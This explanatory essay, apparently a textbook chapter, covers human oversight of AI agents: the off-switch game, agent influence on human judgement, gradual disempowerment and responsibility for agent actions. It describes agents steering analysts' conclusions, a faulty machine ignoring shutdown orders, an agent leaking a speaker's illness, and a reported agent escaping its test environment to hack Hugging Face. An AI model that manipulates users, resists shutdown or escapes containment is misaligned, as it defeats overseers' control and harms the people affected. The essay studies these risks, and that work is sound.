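On a five-member board that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AIs hold *k* seats, the number of these coalitions that are all human is the number of ways to choose three people from the remaining 5 − *k*.

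| Seats held by AIs | All-human coalitions of three | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Human influence falls faster than the number of human seats. The first AI takes one of the five seats but eliminates six of the ten all-human majorities of three. With two AIs, humans still hold most of the seats, but they can decide without an AI's vote only if all three agree. With three AIs, humans cannot decide anything without an AI's vote, but the AIs can decide by themselves. A minimal coalition has three members in every row, so its size does not reflect this loss of influence.

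Replacing directors with AIs combines two of the model's mechanisms: fewer humans take part in the decision, and AIs gain the power to make it. The first can happen without the second. If the board automated part of its work and shrank to three people, all its members would still be human, but two of them could make decisions that used to require three.

The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Three AI directors that reach their views independently would not bring this about, because ten different majorities would remain possible. Three copies of one model that always voted alike would. They would amount to a single voter with three votes out of five, and nobody could win without them. Shared errors between an agent and its checker weaken a safeguard, but on this board the same similarity would decide everything. (A human chair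 who could settle every question alone would also fit the definition, so it describes concentrated power in general, and one has to look at who is in the coalition as well.)

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. The level needs some thought. Requiring a human majority on the five-seat board would still allow two AIs, and only one of the ten possible three-vote coalitions would then be entirely human.

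### Influence without a vote

An AI can affect a decision without holding a seat by shaping which options reach the people who decide, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. Suppose an AI narrows forty bids to a shortlist of three, and five human directors choose a supplier from that list. All ten coalitions are still human, but none of them can choose a supplier that the AI left out. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the mechanisms because people would not know about the excluded options.

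*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, shows how strong a related kind of influence can be. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts who estimate the effects of policies from data to work with an AI coding agent. Their task was to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or end it. The analysts did not know that, at four points in the analysis and again for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

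On the four analytical decisions, they went with the agent's choice 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. But the agent's assigned preferences on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the analytical decisions that led to it.

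More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any of their explanations, although 77 per cent repeated its arguments.

The analysts may have had good reason to follow the agent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. Both options at each step were defensible, so analysts lost no accuracy by deferring to the agent. But if many people defer to the same model, ten teams could reach the same conclusion because their agents all favoured the same options, and readers would mistake this for ten independent confirmations. The researchers suggest that an agent should present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own.

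Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations. A low rate would be as ambiguous as the high approval rate for permission prompts, since the advice may be good. The coin flip avoids this problem by making the agent favour an option at random, regardless of its merits. Any tendency to choose the favoured option therefore measures the agent's influence rather than the quality of its advice. An organisation could run the same test on its own staff, provided it used only choices where either option would be acceptable.

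### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose most of their influence over society without any AI seizing power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. People control institutions partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions depend on them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs employees, so neither can ignore people's interests entirely. If AI replaces human work and thinking, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to take their interests into account.

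The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that need fewer workers might gain political influence, use it to obtain rules that favour automation, and pay for media that make automation seem natural. This could happen without anyone intending it, and each decision might make sense to the person who made it. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and could even lead to human extinction.

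The board is a small model of such a process. Each director might vote for the next AI seat because the last one had improved the board's decisions, so control could pass to AI without anyone proposing it. Boudreaux says the loss might be hard to reverse because AIs that controlled the decisions would have to agree to give them back, people might no longer have the skills to make them, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want organisations to check regularly whether they could still return decisions to people.

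The model provides something to count, but it does not show that any of this is happening. It may also count the wrong thing, because an AI with a vote may be faithfully representing a person. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* imagines a legislature of millions of personal AIs, each trained on one person's beliefs and preferences. Each AI would debate and vote on that person's behalf, and could ask them to vote directly on the issues they cared about most. Such a legislature might contain no all-human coalition, yet someone who now votes once every few years could have more say. Similarly, three AI seats on the board are much less alarming than the table suggests if human shareholders can dismiss the AI directors at any time.

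This is a good objection to treating every seat held by an AI as a loss. How far it answers the larger worry depends on whether people can tell when a proxy has stopped representing them, and can then replace it. Analysts who had absorbed an agent's arguments often regarded the conclusion as their own, and citizens might do the same with the views of a proxy that helped form their opinions. The proxies might also be less varied than the people they represent. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that if a few companies supply most agents, a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately.

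Even a perfectly faithful AI proxy would preserve only explicit control, such as voting. Citizens could still lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

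## When does it help for an AI to defer to a person?

Shareholders can dismiss an AI director and a user can refuse a booking, but they have control only if the AI accepts the decision. Even if developers build in an off switch or an approval step, a capable agent might find a way around it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that the agent would have a reason to, because it can't finish its task once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what kind of agent would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

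One proposal is to build an agent that aims to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. If the person stops it, that is evidence that the action was bad. Modeling such an agent also lets us calculate how much a human decision is worth, and when it is worth less than the agent's own.

### The off-switch game

In the game, a machine is considering one action, whose value to a person is U. Its goal is a high payoff for the person, but it has only a probability for each possible value of U. It can act at once, which gives a payoff of U, or switch itself off, which gives 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and letting the person decide, which yields U if she approves and 0 if she refuses.

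Suppose the person knows U and approves the action only when U isn't negative. Deferring is then worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is nearly sure which. Deferring has this advantage only because the person's choice depends on U. If the switch went off at random, the machine would do at least as well by following its own best guess.

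For example, suppose the agent arranging the trip to Lisbon has found a non-refundable hotel. The booking is worth +10 to the head of the research group if the hotel suits her and −20 if it doesn't. The agent puts the chance that it suits her at 0.8. Suppose also that she mistakenly refuses a fraction *e* of good hotels and approves the same fraction of bad ones. Deferring to her would be worth 8 on average if she made no errors. Refusing good hotels reduces this by 8*e* and approving bad ones reduces it by 4*e*, so deferring is worth 8 − 12*e*. A more precise agent proposes hotels that suit her with probability 0.99.

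| | First agent (0.8) | More precise agent (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 4 | 9.7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer, if she never errs | 8 | 9.9 |
| Defer, if she errs at rate *e* | 8 − 12*e* | 9.9 − 10.1*e* |
| Deferring beats acting if *e* is below | 33% | about 2% |

The first agent should ask her unless she is wrong more than a third of the time, while the second should ask only if she is wrong less than about one time in fifty. Her judgement is equally good in both cases, so within the model, greater precision weakens the case for a human decision. Even a perfect decision adds only 0.2 to what the second agent achieves alone, so a short delay could cancel the benefit.

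*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows the same pattern with a hotel example adapted from Russell. If the value of the booking is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking a perfectly informed person first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

The size of the possible harm matters as well as the agent's precision. In general, deferring is better than acting when *e* is below h / (g + h), where g is the expected gain from the good actions and h is the expected harm from the bad ones. If a bad booking cost the second agent's user 500 instead of 20, perhaps because the site was fraudulent, h would rise from 0.2 to 5 and the limit on *e* would return to about a third. An agent that rarely errs should therefore still ask before actions whose failure would do a lot of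 harm.

### What kind of mistakes does the person make?

Using a single error rate is a simplification, because people who review an agent's work mostly err by approving too much. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If the head of the group caught the same share of the second agent's bad hotels and never refused a good one, deferring would still be better than acting, but only by about 0.03 per booking. Refusing one good hotel in 300 would more than cancel that gain.

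Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person errs less when more is at stake. Under one setting of their formula, she would wrongly refuse the hotel worth +10 about 27 per cent of the time, but wrongly approve the one worth −20 only 12 per cent of the time. Deferring would then be worth 5.4 to the first agent, which is better than acting, and 7.2 to the second, which is much worse than acting.

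*The Off-Switch Game* gives an example of a person who shouldn't decide: a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler would be unlikely to recognise a real fault, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. A machine that is certain of U, the value of its action to the person, should defer only to somebody who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about U.

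### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, which is unrealistic for someone supervising an agent that has just read two hundred web pages. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

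| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, and the person can't see which code it has, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent asks only about new code, which could crash the computer, and runs old code without asking, since the worst outcome there is only −1. So it can be best for an agent to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

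The agent could also tell her which code it has. She would then approve only the two combinations that work, and deferring every time would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Partial communication is less reliable, and can even lead the best-performing agent to defer less often. An approval request that leaves out what the agent found therefore loses much of the benefit of asking.

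Asking also takes up someone's time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) accounts for this in its rule that an agent should defer when its expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. Under this rule, the agent should not always ask where it is least certain, because the person may know even less.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or interrupt a busy person. In its worked example, the agent asks at once if the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

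### What if the agent's estimate is wrong?

All these calculations use the agent's own probabilities. Suppose that the second agent is overconfident, and the hotels it picks suit the head of the group with probability 0.8 instead of the 0.99 it believes. She errs 10 per cent of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring only 8.9, so it books without asking. In reality, acting is worth 4 and deferring 6.8, so the agent's overconfidence stops it from asking when asking would be better.

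Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. They also warned against making an agent as uncertain as possible, because it would be of little use.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how an agent's picture of a person can be wrong. In their simulations, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. The robot infers her preferences from her orders and then either obeys or does what it thinks she would prefer. They measured its obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage", how much more value it produces than a robot that always obeys.

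If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes gives poor orders, the best robot disobeys some of them and she benefits. But if the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot obeys less than it should, and she may be better off with one that always obeys. Suppose the booking agent considers price and location but has no way to represent noise. When its user turns down a cheap, central hotel above a nightclub, the agent would take her refusal for a mistake and, if free to overrule her, book the hotel. Including irrelevant features in the model does much less damage. The robot becomes more obedient and still does better than one that always obeys.

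Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often its method of inference would have led it to follow a person's order if that order were all it knew about the person. With their method, this should happen nearly every time. If it doesn't, the model probably lacks something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

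Even that test depends on parts of the system working properly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a programming error in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. A machine can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error, so it values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty machine prefers the risky option whatever it learns about her preferences, and it ignores an order to shut down. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5 per cent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game loses value on average whatever she does.

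Uncertainty about the person's preferences can't help here, because the error is in a part of the program that the machine treats as certain. Carey's first remedy is to hard-code obedience to a shutdown order. The person can then order the safe option and shut down any machine that takes the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works if it can, and the losses will return.

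Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown doesn't solve this either. If the reward is large, even a machine that works properly shuts down and does nothing useful. If the reward only matches what the machine would have received by continuing, a tiny gain or loss from avoiding the button determines whether the machine avoids it. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, simple module that engineers can verify separately, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it.

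Ordinary software outside the model can enforce a permission rule no matter how sure the agent is that its user would approve. For example, it can block any payment over €300 until the user approves it. The user's decision then holds even when she is wrong and the agent is right, so such rules suit high-stakes actions better than minor ones.

There is less reason to rely on the off-switch theorem to control current agents. Neth notes that it assumes a machine that maximises expected value and updates its beliefs perfectly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Neth adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such decision rules. Whether these models defer therefore has to be tested. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested models on 156 invented scenarios. Every model chose to ask less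 often when it was acting than when it was judging a proposed action, so an agent that gives sensible answers about when to consult its user may still not do so.

### Is the person's judgement independent?

Another assumption of the game, at least as important for a human supervisor, is that the person consults preferences she had before the machine proposed anything. But an agent that proposes a hotel also describes it, chooses the photographs and decides which alternatives to mention.

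Suppose the first agent's presentation is so persuasive that the head of the group approves whatever it proposes in a share *s* of cases and judges perfectly in the rest. Deferring is then worth 8 − 4*s*. If *s* is one half, that is 6. If *s* is 1, it is 4, the same as acting without her. She would still read every proposal and click "approve", and every booking would be logged as a human decision.

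In Anthropic's coin-flip experiment, the analysts mostly went along with whichever option the agent had been assigned, which shows that this kind of influence can be strong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from everyday use. It examines 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, to find those that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

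Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, an AI might confirm a user's belief in a government plot against them. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean 76,000 severe cases.

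These figures count conversations that could do harm. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, since people may never notice the influence or may not return to complain about it.

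The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1 per cent for software development. In some of the worst cases, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them, and appeared to send them unchanged. Some later said of these messages, "it wasn't me". The Secretary Agent's work is more like these conversations than like coding, because the agent writes to people in its principal's name.

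But the low rate for software doesn't prove that programmers judge independently. Sharma and colleagues looked for delusions and for people handing over moral judgements and personal decisions to an AI. An analyst who adopts an agent's defensible choice of method and regards it as their own would show none of these.

Conversations that posed a moderate or severe risk to users also received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, which often included regret, but it was still above average when they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. A person's approval is therefore least informative about an AI's work when the AI has changed what the person believes, because they have no reason to object.

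The share of conversations with at least moderate potential rose in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether it rose because the models changed, the users changed, or a different kind of user began leaving feedback. They studied only one company's service and saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow anyone's judgement over months.

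### Whose intentions does the agent serve?

A misleading description of a hotel changes what the head of the group believes about U. An agent might also change U itself by changing what she wants. Neth notes that the argument for deferring would then fail, because it assumes that asking a person a question doesn't change her preferences. Being able to change them could also give an agent a reason to make her easier to satisfy.

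*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI system showed him some, he would become a believer and want more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth +100 to him as a believer. A system that maximises the sum of these values will therefore convert him if it expects more than two rounds.

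Serving only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it would also lock in whatever he wanted at the start. If he had begun as a believer, the system would work to keep him one. The numbers don't determine whether his original or later preferences should count, because the same numbers could describe someone who hates exercise at first and comes to love it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was so restrictive that the system often did nothing.

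In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed over 400 papers and criticised the common view of alignment as a fixed, one-way process of fitting AI to human goals. Because people's goals change as they use AI, the researchers propose also studying "aligning humans to AI", by which they mean helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems.

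The first two would make a person a better judge of an agent's proposals. Adapting is more ambiguous, since someone who has learned to want whatever the agent offers has also adapted. *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports that letting both sides adapt improved their joint performance by 46 per cent, but its experiments used simulated humans. The paper also acknowledges that how far an AI should shape human behaviour is still an open question.

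This makes it harder to say what it means for an agent to serve its principal's intentions. Suppose the Secretary Agent attaches a note to each speaking invitation, saying that the term looks busy and suggesting a polite refusal. The head of the group usually agrees, and after six months she tells the agent to refuse all invitations by default. When it obeys, it is following her instructions, her intentions and the preferences her behaviour reveals, which are three of the goals of alignment that Shen and colleagues list, but she might never have formed this intention without the notes.

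Another goal on their list is to do what she would want if she were rational and informed. This is at least the right question to ask, but someone has to work out the answer. If the agent does that, it is making the decision again. She can't simply return to what she wanted six months ago either, because she may really have discovered that she prefers research to travel.

She can, however, use a coin-flip test here too. For a few weeks, the agent could leave its note off a random half of the invitations. If she accepted a third of the invitations without notes and only a tenth of those with them, the notes would be determining many of her decisions. She would still have to decide which acceptance rate she preferred.

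## Who answers for what an AI agent does?

Suppose the head of the research group asks her Secretary Agent to organise a workshop. Over ten days it sends about 300 messages, inviting speakers, chasing replies and rearranging the programme. One speaker withdraws and tells the head in confidence that she is seriously ill. A few days later another participant asks the agent why the programme has changed, and the agent tells him about the speaker's illness. The news spreads quickly through their small field, and the speaker wants to know who is responsible.

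The head of the group never saw the message. She had told the agent not to mention unpublished results, but her instructions didn't cover anyone's health. The developer's engineers had never heard of the workshop. Philosophers worried about cases like this long before AI agents could send email. Lawmakers have since written rules to keep people in charge of automated systems.

### The responsibility gap

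Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. For a traditional machine, this principle clearly divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the operator. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

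Machines that learn while in use upset this division. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that records how hard each kind of terrain was to cross and uses those records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the software was sound but acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. The programmer also can't remove such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. Society could refuse to use such machines, but he doesn't think it will.

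He also rejects the remedy of having an expert check each output and take responsibility for it. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. Such a system would be unnecessary if an expert were always there to check it.

Many AI agents don't retrain themselves in use, so the Mars vehicle isn't an exact parallel. Still, no developer can foresee what an agent will do with a particular mailbox. The weak step in the argument is the move from "nobody could have predicted this event" to "nobody is responsible for it". The head of the group couldn't have predicted that particular message, but anyone who gives an agent access to years of private correspondence can predict that the agent might disclose some of it. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning machines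 without adequate warnings.

He also points out that society already tolerates some harms that are nobody's fault, and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. That works well enough for a lost space vehicle, but less well for the speaker, who suffered a personal harm so that somebody else could save time.

### The person who takes the blame

In practice, people usually blame someone even when responsibility is unclear. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

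Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident far worse, and headlines attributed it to human error. Much less attention went to the designers of the control room, or to the managers who had kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

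Elish finds a similar pattern after the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew failed to regain control. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. The certification rules for autopilots also put responsibility on the pilot. Under these rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so a crash after that can only be the pilot's failure.

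A third case was unresolved when Elish wrote. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver and the operators at Three Mile Island were partly to blame, but Elish objects that they received far more of the blame than their share of control justified.

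Human operators do not always become the crumple zone after an accident. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose, and newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish points out that the story broke slowly, after investigators had traced the fault, and that the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. The people most likely to be blamed seem to be those who had some information and some formal power to act.

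If a person who answers an agent's permission prompts approves a harmful command at the sixtieth prompt of the day, the log will show only that she approved it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues propose in *Meaningful human control* (2021) that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. This principle would protect her. A company could apply it before appointing an approver by checking whether she will have the time, knowledge and power to refuse.

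### Does the workshop email pass the test of meaningful human control?

Meaningful human control is an attempt to prevent both problems at the design stage. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted a stricter standard than having a human in the loop. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has little control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turned the phrase into two conditions, tracking and tracing.

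A system satisfies the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. A system can produce good results without satisfying this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

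One way to test the agent in the workshop email example is to ask whether it would have acted differently if the speaker had withdrawn because of a diary clash, which nobody would mind sharing. If it would have passed on either explanation in the same way, it was responding to the participant's question and not to the speaker's need for privacy, and on that evidence it fails the test. A developer could run the same test on a few hundred invented mailboxes, some with a private explanation and some with one that isn't private, and compare how often the agent reveals each kind.

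Baum and colleagues distinguish between reasons close to an action and reasons further back, which explains how an agent can fail this test while doing each task well. The wish to answer a participant promptly is a close reason, while the group head's commitment to keep her colleagues' confidences is further back. Similarly, a self-driving car can brake and change lanes perfectly but still ignore its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

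A single message can't show whether an agent meets the condition, however, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only enough responsiveness for the purpose. An agent that kept illnesses private 999 times out of 1,000 might meet it, even if the speaker's illness was the one it disclosed. They also leave open whose reasons count. If the agent followed a privacy rule set by its developer or a legislature, it could be under meaningful human control even when it ignored its user's wishes. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control.

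The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

The head of the group probably meets the second requirement, since she knows that her correspondents treat the agent's messages as hers. But she may have assumed that it would answer questions about the programme using only the programme itself. The developer's engineers may know that the agent draws on the whole mailbox but consider what it sends the customer's business. In that case nobody has both kinds of understanding, and the email falls into a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a military example, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility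 for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

Whether the condition is met depends on how strictly one reads "in a position to understand". If the developer had mentioned the agent's access to the whole mailbox on page nine of the terms of service, the head of the group would arguably have been in a position to know about it. On such a loose reading, a company could bring an agent under meaningful human control by adding small print. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly want more, because they call for training that makes people able and willing to prevent harm.

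They also suggest changing a system's surroundings so that it meets fewer situations it can't handle, for example by giving automated vehicles their own lanes. Similarly, the head of the group could have given the agent a separate mailbox for the workshop, which would never have contained what the speaker had shared in confidence.

### Answering without being at fault

The conditions for meaningful human control help people design a system, but the speaker still wants an answer after harm has happened. Baum and colleagues propose that whoever sets an agent's rules must answer for the kind of harm their role requires them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability, following earlier work by one of them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener. "Strict" has roughly its legal meaning, so the duty to answer doesn't depend on intention, recklessness or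 negligence.

Answering means giving reasons, which is different from accepting blame. The head of the group might justify what happened by showing that it wasn't a fault. She might offer an excuse, admitting that her instructions should have covered health but explaining why she couldn't reasonably have thought of it. Or she might dispute that the email caused the harm, or that preventing it was part of her role. If she can do none of these, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise. Blame is appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse the failure. The speaker is still owed an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent wrote what it did.

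The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that nobody can be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply, which distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The head of the group could not have stopped that particular email, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against emails of that kind. One such precaution is writing and revising the agent's rules, as anticipatory oversight requires. This repairs the weak step in Matthias's argument, because a person can be answerable for an event without having predicted it.

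Who else must answer depends on what went wrong. If the head of the group had told the agent to keep personal information private and its software failed to apply the rule, the developer must answer. If she left out an obvious rule or never looked at the log, she must answer and may also deserve blame. She and the developer can each owe a full answer for the same email. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that making one party more responsible makes another less so. They accept that this may leave too many people answerable instead of none, but consider that an easier problem because it only requires deciding whom to ask first.

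The proposal covers only cases with a single human principal. For now, Baum and colleagues leave out cases with several principals, several interacting agents, or an institution as the principal, such as a bank or hospital. The proposal also doesn't settle who must pay compensation.

Making the principal answer for the agent could also create new crumple zones. The principal is often the person nearest to the agent, and news coverage may quickly blur the distinction between answering for an action and being to blame for it. The operators at Three Mile Island were blamed even though they could have given a very good account of why they shut off the pumps. Baum and colleagues can reply that the developer must answer as well, but an injured person may find it much easier to get an answer from an individual than from a large company.

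### Luck and paperwork

Baum and colleagues themselves discuss two objections, the older of which concerns moral luck. Suppose two heads of research groups give their agents identical instructions that don't mention health. A speaker in one group falls ill, but nobody in the other does. Both heads took the same care, yet only one has to face an injured colleague. It seems unfair that events outside their control should make such a difference.

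Baum and colleagues reply that both were answerable all along for what happened within their roles, and that luck doesn't turn a reasonable omission into a fault. The unlucky one can escape blame by offering a good excuse. This is a fair reply about blame, but part of the unfairness remains, because even a blameless person finds it unpleasant to have to explain herself to a colleague whose illness has become public. Baum and colleagues grant this, and argue that taking on a role always means accepting some luck. A surgeon, for example, has to face the family after a death that nobody could have prevented.

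That comparison works best for someone who chose to use an agent and benefits from it, and less well for an employee whose company told her to use one and wrote most of the agent's rules. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers and regulators may constrain what a principal can write. In the employee's case, the principle that responsibility should match authority suggests that the employer should answer for much of what the agent does.

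The other objection is that their method could create an illusion of control. It produces written rules, inspection records and lists of revisions, which look reassuring, but an organisation could produce them all without changing how its agent behaves. Baum and colleagues admit that their framework does not prevent this, though they argue that it makes the pretence easier to detect.

They have a point, since an auditor could change a rule in a test copy of the agent and see whether its behaviour changes, or check whether anyone has revised a rule after finding a problem. A year of weekly inspections that never led to a revision would be suspicious. A complete file also wouldn't release the head of the group from her duty to the speaker, because answerability doesn't depend on paperwork. But someone has to check more than the file, and an organisation that only wants to appear in control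 won't volunteer to do it.

### Why the agent can't answer for itself

Making the agent bear the consequences would not avoid these difficulties at present, as DeBardeleben (2026) explains in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. A scientist who hides a failed check to make a simulation look successful knows she is risking her career, but an agent told to get the same simulation to finish has no career to lose. Engineers can fix the problem afterwards by retraining the agent or shutting it down, but that prospect doesn't deter the agent beforehand. Giving agents a stake in their own survival might make penalties effective, but it would also give them a reason to hide mistakes and resist shutdown.

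People and organisations therefore bear the consequences. DeBardeleben describes how, in July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. Nobody had directed the individual steps, so on Matthias's reasoning there might seem to be a gap in responsibility, but DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place.

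Legal liability determines who pays when an agent causes harm, and it can give companies a reason to make such choices more carefully. It influences an agent only through what the company does beforehand, such as limiting the agent's permissions or requiring approval for certain actions.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act writes some of these measures into law. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

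- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
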